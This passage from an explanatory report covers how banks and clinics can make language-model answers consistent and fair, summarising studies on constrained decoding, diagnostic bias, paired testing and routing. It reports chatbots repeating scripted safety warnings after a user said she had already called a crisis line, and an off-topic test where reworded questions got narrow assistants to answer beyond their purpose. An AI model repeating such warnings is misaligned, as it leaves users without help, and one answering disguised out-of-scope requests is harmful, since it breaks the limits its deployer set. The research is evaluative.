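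Reddy and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the model writes a free draft and then a constrained answer with the draft in view. It beat ordinary blocking by an average of 10.6 points across six models and four sets of problems. On the competition problems, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 47.6% to 58.6%, well below the 76.0% the model reached with a free reply.

In the one-reply version, the software needs a signal that the reasoning is over. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues tested an opening brace as one such signal, but it cut the reasoning short when models wrote a brace partway through. Qwen3.5 9B solved 62% of the school maths problems with the brace and 93% when the software waited for the marker that ends a reply. The final answer added only 5 to 20 tokens.

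A model can also use up its token limit while it is still reasoning. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) reports that this leaves an empty answer, and counts such cases as errors. A bank should have a person review any empty decision, and should never let its software fill in a default value.

The constrained answer can contradict the reasoning above it. In one example from *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model's reasoning ended with "$52,500" but the answer field held "52". The comma probably caused the error. If a field accepts only digits, the software blocks the comma after "52", and the model may then close the field. An early repayment charge of £5,000 could become £5 in the same way. The lender can ask for numbers without commas in the prompt and use ordinary software to compare the field with the last figure in the reasoning.

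Converting the reply with a second model carries a different risk, because the second model may change the answer. In the 2024 logs, the converting model sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one by removing stray hyphens and spaces. This raises test scores, but an auditor would find that the recorded reasoning doesn't match the decision.

Estimates of the extra time vary widely. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), which tested small models, found that blocking took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as an ordinary reply on school maths problems. Ray's calendar entries took 1.69 seconds with the schema and 1.63 without. The extra time grows with the schema's complexity and the length of text it covers, which is another reason to constrain only the answer.

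### Diagnoses and financial text

Constrained generation suits classification better than maths. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did as well as free text on most of their classification tasks and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly with JSON mode on DDXPlus, where the model picks one of 49 diseases based on a patient's profile. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors in choosing one.

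Nguyen and colleagues repeated the diagnosis task with two small models from 2024, along with another of Tam and colleagues' tasks, MultiFin, which sorts financial text into five topics. They compared three ways of getting a label:

| Method | Diagnosis, Llama 3 8B | Diagnosis, Gemma 2 9B | Financial topic, Llama 3 8B | Financial topic, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema covers reasoning and answer | 23.4% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 70.2% |
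| Free reply, second model extracts the label | 12.0% | 22.9% | 60.3% | 70.0% |
| Free reasoning, then constrained answer | 30.6% | 50.1% | 64.5% | 70.0% |

The method made no real difference to Gemma on financial topics, while Llama did better with free reasoning on both tasks. The second method scored poorly on diagnosis partly because the second model sometimes put a phrase before a correct disease name, and the marking required an exact match. The comparison doesn't include plain free replies, so it can't show how much the constraint helped or hurt overall. The diagnosis scores, between 12% and 53%, are also far too low for clinical use, whatever the format.

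Both tasks satisfy the proof's key assumption by design, because the right label is always on the list. A patient who writes to a clinic may have a disease that isn't among the 49 listed, and then a model restricted to that list will always give a wrong diagnosis. An insurer that codes claims or a bank that sorts complaints has the same problem with any case its categories don't cover. Before relying on benchmarks like these, a firm should test its own cases with and without the schema, including some that fit none of the labels.

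### Choosing the permitted values

A schema needs a value for every outcome the firm would accept, including those in which the system makes no decision. One catch-all value for these may not be enough. If the value is "not enough information", the bank can ask the applicant for a payslip, but if it is "outside these categories", a person has to read the case. For the patient who writes only "I've been dizzy since I started the tablets", the most useful value is "ask a follow-up question", with a field for the question. As with retrieval, the firm should then measure whether the model abstains too often as well as too rarely, because a model can overuse these values.

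The names of the permitted values also affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy almost unchanged, but permitting only substitutes with the same meaning, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", lowered it by 6 to 9 points. A bank whose prompt refers to "approve" and "decline" should use those words in its schema, then let ordinary software translate them into internal codes.

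A firm that runs its own model can also record the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling. In the loan example this figure is 0.55, so almost half of the model's probability was on tokens outside the list. Reddy and colleagues use the same quantity to choose between several drafts. A lender could use it to send doubtful cases to an underwriter, provided it first checks on labelled cases that wrong decisions are more common when the figure is low.

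Forcing a model to follow a format can also weaken its refusals, because a schema with no place for a refusal blocks the words the model would normally use to decline a harmful request.

Constrained generation does not make free-text fields less variable. SQL queries often come out the same, as in Khatchadourian and Franco's drift tests, but an "explanation" field accepts any text, so two runs can return the same decision with different reasons. The stated reason in a refusal letter has to match the record, so the lender should have the model choose from a list of specific reasons and leave only the surrounding explanation free. The list may omit the true reason, however, and the nearest listed reason would then be inaccurate.

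### A short list of acne treatments

The same idea can limit what a system does as well as what it writes. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a renewal repeats a doctor's earlier choice.

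Supervision of the acne pilot loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 would lower the limit to 0.6%. The later reviews find a mistake only after the patient has the prescription.

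The system can still choose wrongly from the list, but the harm is limited because it can't prescribe tablets with more serious side effects. A patient whose rash isn't acne needs none of the listed treatments, so the list is safe only if the system can also prescribe nothing and refer the patient to a doctor.

How a firm enforces a list of permitted treatments affects what it can learn from its records. If the software blocks tokens that would name an unlisted treatment, a model that would have chosen tablets writes the name of a cream instead, and the record shows an ordinary prescription. If the model writes its choice freely and separate software rejects anything off the list, the record includes the rejected choice, so a doctor can see which patients the list didn't cover.

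## Adapting answers to the user while treating like cases alike

All four methods can help a system treat two customers alike, but a firm still has to decide which customers are alike, because any two messages to a bank will differ in some way. If one customer overpaid in March and the other didn't, the charge may well differ, but a misspelling such as "morgage" should make no difference to the answer.

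### Which differences should count

A fact about a user can matter to one part of a reply but not another. A patient with limited English who describes a swollen tongue needs the same instruction to call 999 as anyone else with that symptom, but in words they can follow. A firm therefore needs a list of which parts of a reply may change for each kind of difference between users.

| Difference between two users | What may change | What should stay the same |
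|---|---|---|
| An overpayment in March | The charge | The rule for working it out |
| Pregnancy, for a patient on ramipril | The advice | The warning signs that call for 999 |
| Low income or money worries | The help the bank offers | The charge |
| Limited English or a low reading level | Language, length and vocabulary | The figure or the triage level |
| Distress | Tone, and whether a person takes over | The facts |
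| Spelling or stray spaces | Nothing | Everything |
| A name that suggests an ethnic group | Nothing | Everything |

The last two rows look too obvious to need writing down, but language models break both rules.

### Same symptoms, different patient

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested whether a patient's identity alone could change a diagnosis. They wrote short descriptions of a patient with an eating problem, each opening with the patient's gender, ethnicity, age group, income level, command of English and type of area. They varied these details and kept the wording of the symptoms identical, character for character.

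Each of the 192 combinations of details appeared in three writing styles and with two sets of symptoms, one a clear case of anorexia and the other ambiguous, for a total of 1,152 descriptions. Ten models from five companies had to give a single diagnosis for each description, at a temperature of 0.1.

In the clear cases, the models nearly always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of White patients and 7.4% of Latine patients. About half of the answers about White men and boys gave a diagnosis of depression, but none of the 720 answers about White women and girls did.

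The paper describes Latine patients as over nine times more likely than White patients to get a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their diagnosis rate was a little under three times as high, which is still a very large gap between patients with the same symptoms.

Chance explains very little of it. McCalla and colleagues gave 192 of the descriptions to eight of the models again, at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and the diagnosis was the same in 97.5% of the 1,536 comparisons. A hospital that tested one of these models by running each case twice would conclude it was very consistent.

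The study can't show which patients got the better diagnosis. In the ambiguous example printed in the paper, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, which is evidence against anorexia. The instructions also allowed the model to give only the name of a diagnosis, so it couldn't ask for more information, and McCalla and colleagues think this may have enlarged the differences. A clinic would recreate the same conditions if its schema had no value for abstaining.

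The models were also fairly old, with none from the GPT-5 or Gemini families. But Black patients had higher odds of a depression diagnosis than White patients in all ten, and choosing a more capable model did not prevent the disparity. The odds ratio was smallest in a small Llama model (2.69) and largest in Mistral's advanced model (11.72).

Some illnesses are more common in some groups, which could justify a model in considering a patient's identity when the statistics are sound. But doctors have historically underdiagnosed anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients, so a model that learned from their records would repeat their omissions. In an ambiguous case, a clinic would learn far more from asking whether the patient fears gaining weight than from knowing the patient's ethnicity.

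### Typos and tone in patients' messages

An auditor would probably check whether a model's answers change with a patient's ethnicity, but few would check for the effect of extra spaces. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took just over 200 written cases, including patients' questions, and altered each in nine ways that did not change the medical facts. They added typos, stray spaces, exclamation marks, hesitant phrases or colourful language such as "good heavens", changed the capitalisation, and swapped or removed references to gender. Four models, including GPT-4, advised each patient, and the researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource.

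The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some advice would have changed even without an alteration. The researchers therefore measured how much more often the advice changed after an alteration than after asking again. On average, advice on managing at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often after an alteration. The increase was 7.0 points for typos and 12.9 points for colourful language.

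MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports this as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the paper's figure of 7.3 percentage points includes changes in both directions. Changes towards staying at home rose by 4.6 points, and those that were mistaken, judged against clinicians' answers, rose by 4.1 points. Women were more likely than men to get mistaken advice to stay at home.

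An appendix reports that advice changed in 24% of cases at a temperature of zero. This figure isn't usable because the accompanying table also lists 24% for unaltered messages, where the text assumes the advice doesn't change.

A follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten doctors on similar rewrites. It put each version to a model three times and kept the majority answer, which removes much of the random variation. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors (90.5%). When the patient wrote colourfully, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points.

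A rewrite might change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of doctors made the same recommendation for both versions. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1 32B lost 14.2. The doctors' scores barely changed, largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. MedGemma 27B was the steadiest model, losing 1.3 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

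The two studies found errors in opposite directions. The 2025 models tended to recommend less care after a rewrite, while the later ones recommended more unnecessary care than doctors did, and more still after rewrites. A clinic therefore has to find out which way its own model errs, because it can't fix the problem by making every recommendation a little more cautious.

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added irrelevant statements, such as a mention of an unrelated illness, to exam questions, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. Giving the models retrieved documents didn't remove the effect and sometimes lowered accuracy further.

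Deterministic decoding doesn't make a model answer different versions of the same message consistently, because each version is a new input. If stray spaces in a message lead a model to tell a patient to stay at home, greedy decoding will give the patient the same bad advice every time they send that message.

### Advice about money

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, looked for the same kind of variation in advice on saving and investing. They asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot, and kept 952. They then simulated people's financial lives year by year. At each age, they sent GPT-5.2 a message from a respondent in similar circumstances, with the finances changed to match the simulated person's, and had the simulated person follow the advice.

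Average simulated wealth at age 60 was $60,000, or 4.1%, lower with messages written by women than with messages written by men. It was 5.7% lower with messages from people who had never asked an AI about money than with messages from people who had. Each comparison used the same simulated pay, job losses and market returns, so the gaps come from what respondents wrote and how the model responded.

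To separate the effect of writing style from that of stated gender, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. GPT-5.2 recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less into diversified share funds when a woman's message carried the female label than when a man's carried the male label. The writing accounted for 0.96 points and the label for 0.54. Labels for race had no measurable effect, but Choukhmane and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to be careful with explicit statements such as "I am Black", so a name or dialect might still have an effect.

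Half a percentage point is tiny compared with the model's ordinary variation: when the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. On those figures, a bank would need roughly 2,300 pairs of messages for an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect. No customer would notice it, but random differences tend to cancel out over the years, while the label keeps pushing women towards safer and usually less profitable investments.

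It is harder to say whether the 0.96 points are unfair. Women in the survey wrote more about debt and safe savings products, and men wrote more about stocks. Cautious advice suits a woman who asks about safe products because she prefers them, but it keeps her at a disadvantage if she asks because nobody has ever explained share funds to her. A bank can't tell her reason from the message, so its assistant should ask about her attitude to risk.

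A model that doesn't ask for missing facts will assume them. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collects 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented Indian customers who differed in gender, caste, education and other details. The model had to estimate each customer's finances as well as give advice. It estimated that men had 60.1% more money than comparable women before the advice and 46.8% more after it. Most of this gap therefore comes from the model's assumptions and reveals little about the quality of its advice, although the model did steer men more towards investing and starting businesses, and women more towards cautious saving.

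### What people gain from a fitted answer

A firm could remove these gaps by sending everyone the same text, but it would also lose helpful adaptation. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer shares when messages mentioned an uncertain economy, in line with economic theory. Its advice after a job loss was worse, because it recommended sharp spending cuts even when people had enough savings to live on.

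Attaching the customer's full financial details to the message left the job-loss advice almost unchanged. The researchers' own prompt did better. It listed the same details but also asked for professional lifetime planning in the customer's interest. A bank that connects its assistant to customers' account records therefore shouldn't assume that this alone will make the advice fit each customer.

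The records can also be wrong. Clinicians who assessed MedEduChat, a chatbot that draws on a patient's medical record, warned of manual errors, confusing abbreviations and missing data (*Personalizing Prostate Cancer Education for Patients Using an EHR-Integrated LLM Agent*, 2024). An explanation based on the wrong test result could do more harm than a general leaflet, because the patient would reasonably assume it applies to them. Asking patients to confirm the main facts first would catch some of these errors.

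User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an answer fits the user. In the Woebot trial, people were about equally satisfied with both versions, although one interpreted their problems far more accurately. Choukhmane and colleagues' results show what would happen to people who followed the advice, but not whether anyone would follow it.

Interviews are better at showing what people look for. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used generative chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Most described the chatbots as patient, kind and always available, and valued feeling understood. Most also wanted the chatbot to remember them between conversations.

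Many of them disliked the scripted safety messages. Anna, from the Czech Republic, told a chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and that it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. A man called A.D. began to avoid words that might set off a warning, which is itself a safety problem because a system can't respond to a danger that its user hides.

A health app can apply the same escalation criteria to everyone and still adapt its wording to what each person has said. Anna needed a different source of help from the one she had just tried, and a fixed list of helplines might not have given her one.

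Nineteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are or whether the chatbots improved anyone's health. People who gave up on chatbots early, or came to harm, were probably less likely to take part. The interviews also provide no information about people who saw a doctor in time because of a scripted warning. Complaints about safety messages support improving the messages more than removing them.

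The FCA's October guidance on AI covers vulnerable customers, meaning people whose circumstances, such as illness, bereavement or low confidence with money, make them more likely to come to harm. Vulnerability often shows in a customer's tone and spelling, which shouldn't affect a charge or a triage level. A system that ignored style altogether would treat like cases alike, but it would miss a bereaved customer who needs to talk to someone.

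A bank can set the charge using only the facts on its list. It can separately check the message for signs of distress to decide whether to offer the customer a person to talk to or help with payments. If the check wrongly detects distress, the customer gets an offer of help they didn't need.

### Ready-made suggestions for similar customers

Britain's targeted support regime uses a similar idea. According to the FCA, since 6 April 2026 authorised banks, pension providers and other firms have been able to make suggestions designed for groups of customers who share characteristics. The regime covers pensions and investments, so it doesn't apply to a mortgage charge.

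A pension provider might suggest the same mixed fund to every customer who is within ten years of retirement and holds their whole pension in cash, whatever the customer's name or spelling. This suggestion is more specific than a leaflet for everyone but less personal than advice from someone who has studied the customer's affairs.

The weak point is the definition of the group. A customer eleven years from retirement gets no suggestion, and a customer with a terminal illness gets an unsuitable one. The provider needs to decide which circumstances exclude a customer and ask about them before suggesting anything. It should also have ordinary software assign customers to groups from their answers, because a model working from free text could again treat similar customers differently if they phrased things differently. Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules*, a law firm's note, advises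 firms to start on their strategies for dividing up customers before launch.

The FCA estimates that about 23 million people get too little help from the existing market (Pensions Age, *FCA opens targeted support authorisation gateway*). When it confirmed the targeted support regime, the forecast was that at least 18 million people would use it within a decade (Baxter, 2025, *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026*).

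Targeted support began slowly, with only 19 firms using the FCA's support service for future applicants in January (Panayi, *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live*, 2026). Royal London was among the first firms to get approval, and Aviva followed in June with plans for a phased launch over the summer (Professional Pensions, *Aviva gets targeted support green light*, 2026). On 1 December Legal & General launched a retirement income product with targeted support built in (Professional Pensions, *L&G launches retirement solution with embedded targeted support*, 2026). These are signs that firms are joining, but they don't show whether customers follow the suggestions or end up better off.

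People who don't fit a group may soon have another option, because the final rules in the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026), published on 2 December, make it easier for firms to give personal advice on a limited question. The rules apply from 2 June 2027, according to *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026).

### Testing with two kinds of pairs

The pairs of cases that measure adaptability differ in one relevant fact. A firm also needs pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as spelling, and so should get the same decision. The firm needs to score the two kinds separately.

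For $n$ pairs that should match, let $d(a_i)$ and $d(b_i)$ be the decisions on the two messages in pair $i$, and let $d'(a_i)$ be the decision when the firm sends the first message again unchanged. The score is the extra change that the rewording causes, which follows the method that Gourabathina and colleagues used in 2025:

$$X=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d(a_i)\neq d(b_i)]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d(a_i)\neq d'(a_i)]$$

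If a clinic's triage level differs in 18 of 200 pairs, and in 6 of 200 when the clinic sends the same message twice, $X$ is 9% minus 3%, or 6 percentage points. Ideally, $X$ is zero. On a fully deterministic system, the second term (3% here) is zero.

For $m$ pairs that should differ, let $y(u_j)$ and $y(v_j)$ be the right answers to the two messages in pair $j$. The score is the share of pairs in which the system gets both right:

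$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[d(u_j)=y(u_j)\text{ and }d(v_j)=y(v_j)]$$

Counting how often the two answers differ isn't enough, because a system that answered at random would do well. Suppose two customers each owe £90,000 in June at a charge rate of 5%. The first has owed that amount since January, and the second overpaid £10,000 in March. The right charge is £4,500 for the first and £5,000 for the second. An assistant that multiplies the rate by the June balance quotes £4,500 to both, so it fails this pair even if misspelling "mortgage" never changes its figure.

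Averaging the two scores would hide such failures. A system that sent every customer the same reply would have a perfect $X$ of zero and an $R$ of zero. The firm should also break $X$ down by type of rewording and by direction, since a change from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" is more worrying than the reverse.

Someone qualified has to confirm that the firm has classified each pair correctly. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, no doctor saw two versions of the same case, so none could simply repeat an earlier judgment. Rewrites by a language model may not resemble real patients' writing, so a clinic should include real messages where it has permission to use them. To test for bias, the clinic should vary names and dialect as well as explicit statements of identity.

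The model should also get each message in a new conversation, as it would from a real customer. In a test of allocating medical resources, *Same Facts, Different Updates* compares this set-up with one where the model sees both versions together, and reports that the choice of set-up affects the model's behaviour.

When a pair fails, deleting the offending detail before the message reaches the model is not a reliable fix. Gourabathina and colleagues found in 2025 that removing references to gender changed the advice on managing at home by 7.4 points, almost as much as swapping the gender did (7.8 points). Choukhmane and colleagues found most of the gender gap in messages that never stated the writer's gender, so a bank that deleted every "I am a woman" would leave most of the gap in place.

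## Combining the methods and keeping the result stable

Once a firm has decided which facts about a person may change each part of a reply, it can choose a method for each part. Few services can rely on a single method, because even a short reply usually mixes exact figures, approved wording and free-form explanation.

### The mortgage reply

For example, the customer who owed £100,000 and overpaid £10,000 in March asks in June, "How much to clear the loan early?" The model first picks the type of question from a fixed list, which includes "something else" for anything that needs a member of staff. The assistant then asks the customer to confirm the choice and give a payment date.

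Ordinary software works out the charge from the account record. At a 5% rate, the charge for paying on 30 June is £5,000. If the rate falls to 4% on 1 July (an invented figure), the software can calculate the charge for that date too, and the customer learns that waiting a day would save £1,000, less a day's interest. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommend this division of work in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, with the model interpreting the question and explaining the result while calculators do the arithmetic. They don't test a system, but a calculator that contains the six-month rule will at least apply it to every customer.

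A template gives the charge and warns that the figure holds only for the stated date. The software inserts the £5,000 directly into the template, so the model can't miscopy it. The model then uses the retrieved mortgage terms to explain why the charge isn't £4,500. It can vary the tone and length of the explanation and write in the customer's language.

Before the reply goes out, the software compares every amount, percentage and date in the explanation with the calculator's output and the retrieved terms. If one doesn't match, the software drops the explanation and sends the rest, so the customer still gets the right figure, with an offer to speak to someone. This check can't catch a wrong reason that contains no numbers, such as blaming the charge on a missed payment.

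### The patient reply

The clinic's assistant checks for urgent signs before the model writes anything. If a patient writes "my tongue feels too big for my mouth", it sends the fixed 999 message and alerts a clinician. If a patient writes only "I've been dizzy since I started the tablets", it asks an approved question about how sudden and severe the dizziness is. If a patient reports a dry cough, the assistant asks about pregnancy, and then the model writes a reply from the ramipril leaflet. At first a clinician reads each reply the model writes before it goes out, and later checks a sample.

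*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a working assistant with a similar design that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp in India. Rules look for explicit phrases such as "heavy bleeding". If no rule matches, the software compares the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms and sends an expert-written template if the similarity is high enough. Otherwise the model answers from guidelines, but it must start with an urgency label so that the software can still replace the answer with a template.

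The rules ignore a danger phrase if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. This prevents false alarms from "no chest pain", but the rules would also miss "I got no sleep because of chest pain", which the later checks would then have to catch.

The team tested the whole system on 450 messages in English, Hindi and Assamese, based on 150 patient profiles written by experts. It missed 31 of the 270 cases that needed urgent or same-day care and raised 24 false alarms among the other 180. Jha and colleagues report that 97% of the 135 immediate emergencies triggered some kind of escalation. However, 14 of those got the advice for same-day care and the system missed another four altogether, so 18 of the 135 (13%) did not get the emergency message.

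Of the system's 263 escalations, 103 came from the checks before the model wrote and 160 came afterwards, so a clinic that relied only on rules and symptom matching would probably miss many urgent messages.

### Comparing whole designs

A firm can compare designs by counting wrong answers and handovers to staff. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 enquiries. The last three columns combine the two counts into one total, treating a wrong answer as being as bad as 5, 20 or 100 handovers.

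| Design | Answered | Wrong | Passed to staff | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 5,500 | 110 | 4,500 | 5,050 | 6,700 | 15,500 |
| Grounded generation only | 8,800 | 352 | 1,200 | 2,960 | 8,240 | 36,400 |
| Templates first, then grounded generation | 9,100 | 290 | 900 | 2,350 | 6,700 | 29,900 |
| Staff only | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

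Templates first beats grounded generation alone on both counts, whatever an error costs. Against templates alone, it saves 3,600 handovers and adds 180 wrong answers. If $r$ is the cost of a wrong answer in handovers, it is cheaper when

$$180\,r < 3{,}600, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < 20$$

The extra 3,600 answers have an error rate of 5%, and 20 is one divided by 5%. By the same rule, a system should answer a group of questions only if its error rate on them is below $1/r$. At $r=100$ the limit is 1%, so even the templates, which are wrong 2% of the time, cost more than having staff answer everything.

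If a handover costs a bank £6, the break-even point is £120 per wrong answer. A mistake about branch hours costs far less than that, and a £500 error in a mortgage quotation costs more. A missed emergency at a clinic does more harm than any number of saved phone calls could make up for. This is the main reason finance and healthcare may choose differently with the same error rates.

An average break-even point can still mislead, so the bank should repeat the calculation for each topic. Suppose 2,600 of the extra 3,600 answers explain general terms, with 60 wrong, and 1,000 concern charges, with 120 wrong. The break-even points are then about 43 handovers per wrong answer for general terms and 8 for charges. The bank could let the model explain terms and use a calculator or a person for charges.

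The calculation also assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they get 1% of the 3,600 handovers wrong, the extra errors fall from 180 to 144 and the break-even point rises to 25. For a clinic, how soon someone picks up a handover also matters.

### Sending a message to the wrong place

Any design with several parts needs a router to decide which part handles a message. *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations* (Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Oracle staff built for general customer support. The software scores how closely a message resembles each known question. Above 0.85, the customer gets the prepared answer. Between 0.5 and 0.85, a language model blends the prepared answer with one generated from retrieved documents. Below 0.5, the customer gets only generated text. Pattnayak and colleagues report 95% accuracy on 10,000 queries.

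A bank shouldn't copy these settings. Blending rewrites approved text, and the messages the system recognises least get the freest method. The threshold for a prepared answer also moves with customers' ratings:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(\text{share of negative ratings} - \text{share of positive ratings})$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold moves. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, 70 positive and 30 negative ratings would lower it from 0.85 to 0.83. A question that scores 0.84 would get blended text one week and the prepared answer the next, though no one at the firm had decided on the change. Ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy, since a customer who gets a quotation £500 too low will probably be pleased with it. It would be safer to collect the ratings and have a person change the threshold after testing.

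Fixed rules can answer some requests before they reach the model. *RAGAL* (2026), a support assistant for a government agency, uses rules to tell users who request live data that it has no access to the database. A bank's assistant could handle requests to move money the same way.

Other messages have nothing to do with the service. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants with narrow purposes, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and gave them exam questions on unrelated subjects. They then had a model reword each one to look relevant to the assistant's purpose, without changing the question's meaning. The table gives the English results for six commercial models.

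| Model | Accepted proper questions | Refused off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. The cheaper models, which a busy helpline has good reason to use, did worst. Answering one question that should have been refused also made a model more likely to answer others. The open model Llama 3.3 70B, set up as a personnel assistant, refused 68.9% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation but 2.8% after it had answered one.

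Lei and colleagues tried adding a line to each message telling the model to go back to its original instructions. Flash-Lite then refused 93.8% of disguised questions, up from 37.3%, but it accepted only 56.6% of proper ones. Asking the model to restate the user's request in its shortest form before answering raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions by less, from 63.4% to 74.5%, but GPT-5 still accepted 98.4% of proper ones.

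Real messages are harder to sort than exam questions. "I've had a stroke and can't manage the payments" mentions an illness, but it is clearly a mortgage question, from a customer who may be vulnerable. A bank's scope tests should include many messages like this.

### Simulated customers

Staff can't hold thousands of test conversations before every change, so some firms use models to simulate customers. *Large-Scale Chatbot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (Iglesias, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes how NatWest's AI researchers tested a customer chatbot this way at a large British bank. They built each simulated customer from a real past conversation, with its case details and transactions, after masking sensitive data.

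In 600 transcripts, the simulated customers said much the same things as the real ones in different words, which makes them an easy source of rewordings. They were also more polite than real people with a complaint. When the researchers instructed them to be angry, their scores on a personality test moved in the expected direction.

The bank can then hold a case constant and change only the customer's mood, age or command of English. Iglesias and colleagues report stable results across these groups, except that the chatbot reached more inconclusive verdicts with confused customers, who gave it too little information. They keep the chatbot's own scores private, so readers can't judge how large a difference the test would have detected.

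In a second test, the simulated customer left out a detail, got one wrong or invented one in 24 of 750 transcripts (3.2%), and the case ended up in the wrong category. A bank checking whether its chatbot fails in 1% of conversations would find more errors by the simulator than by the chatbot, so someone has to read the failed conversations before blaming the chatbot.

Simulated customers are also modeled only on people who contacted the bank and got far enough to leave a transcript. This leaves out customers who gave up at the first menu, who may be the ones a new assistant most needs to serve.

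### What human review can catch

Human reviewers disagree with one another, which limits how well they can catch what the other checks miss. Three maternal health experts rated 59 replies from the Indian project. Their agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.45 for medical correctness and 0.14 for the quality of communication. The differences between their ratings were small, averaging 0.27 points for correctness after Jha and colleagues converted the four-point ratings to a scale of 1 to 3. Still, if a clinic asks one reviewer whether a reply is good enough, the answer depends partly on which reviewer it asks.

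Reviewers also see only the cases the system shows them. The assistant answered 17 of 781 real questions with a template, and the same experts checked all 17 and judged 15 correct. This does not show whether the assistant missed urgent messages among the other 764, so a clinic should have someone read a random sample of the messages that triggered no alarm.

Time also limits human review. At three minutes each, reading the 3,600 extra answers in the invented comparison would take 180 hours. Bank of America's tool for service staff aims to offer guidance in under three seconds during a call, according to Bacudo, so employees have little chance to check it. A firm can measure how well review works by slipping drafts with known errors in among the rest. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors, about 36 of the 180 extra wrong answers would still reach customers.

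### Models that change or disappear

Providers update the models they host, so the version a firm validated may not be the one running, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of AI trading systems. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* raises the same problem for patients' questions and calls for version control. Where a provider offers a fixed version, the firm should use it and note its withdrawal date.

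Sometimes the firm itself changes the model. Jha and colleagues tested their assistant with GPT-4 Turbo and launched it in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system's overall design stayed the same, but the published triage results are for the earlier model. In those results, 160 of the 263 escalations came from a final check after the model had written its answer. If the new model words its answers differently or assigns different urgency labels, that check could catch more or fewer emergencies.

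Revised documents cause a less obvious kind of inconsistency. Suppose a lender raises its free overpayment allowance from 10% to 15%. That number is in the calculator, in several templates and in the terms that the model retrieves. If someone updates only the terms, the model's explanation will contradict the calculated figure above it. The lender should keep a list of every place each rule appears and update them all in one release.

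When a provider withdraws a model, the firm may have no approved replacement ready. It can fall back on templates and staff, since neither depends on the model that writes the explanations. In the invented comparison, this would raise handovers from 900 to 4,500 per 10,000 enquiries, so the plan works only if the firm can find five times as many staff hours at short notice.

### Keeping a record of what nobody can regenerate

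After a model has gone, the log is the only evidence of what it wrote. For a mortgage reply, the log should hold:

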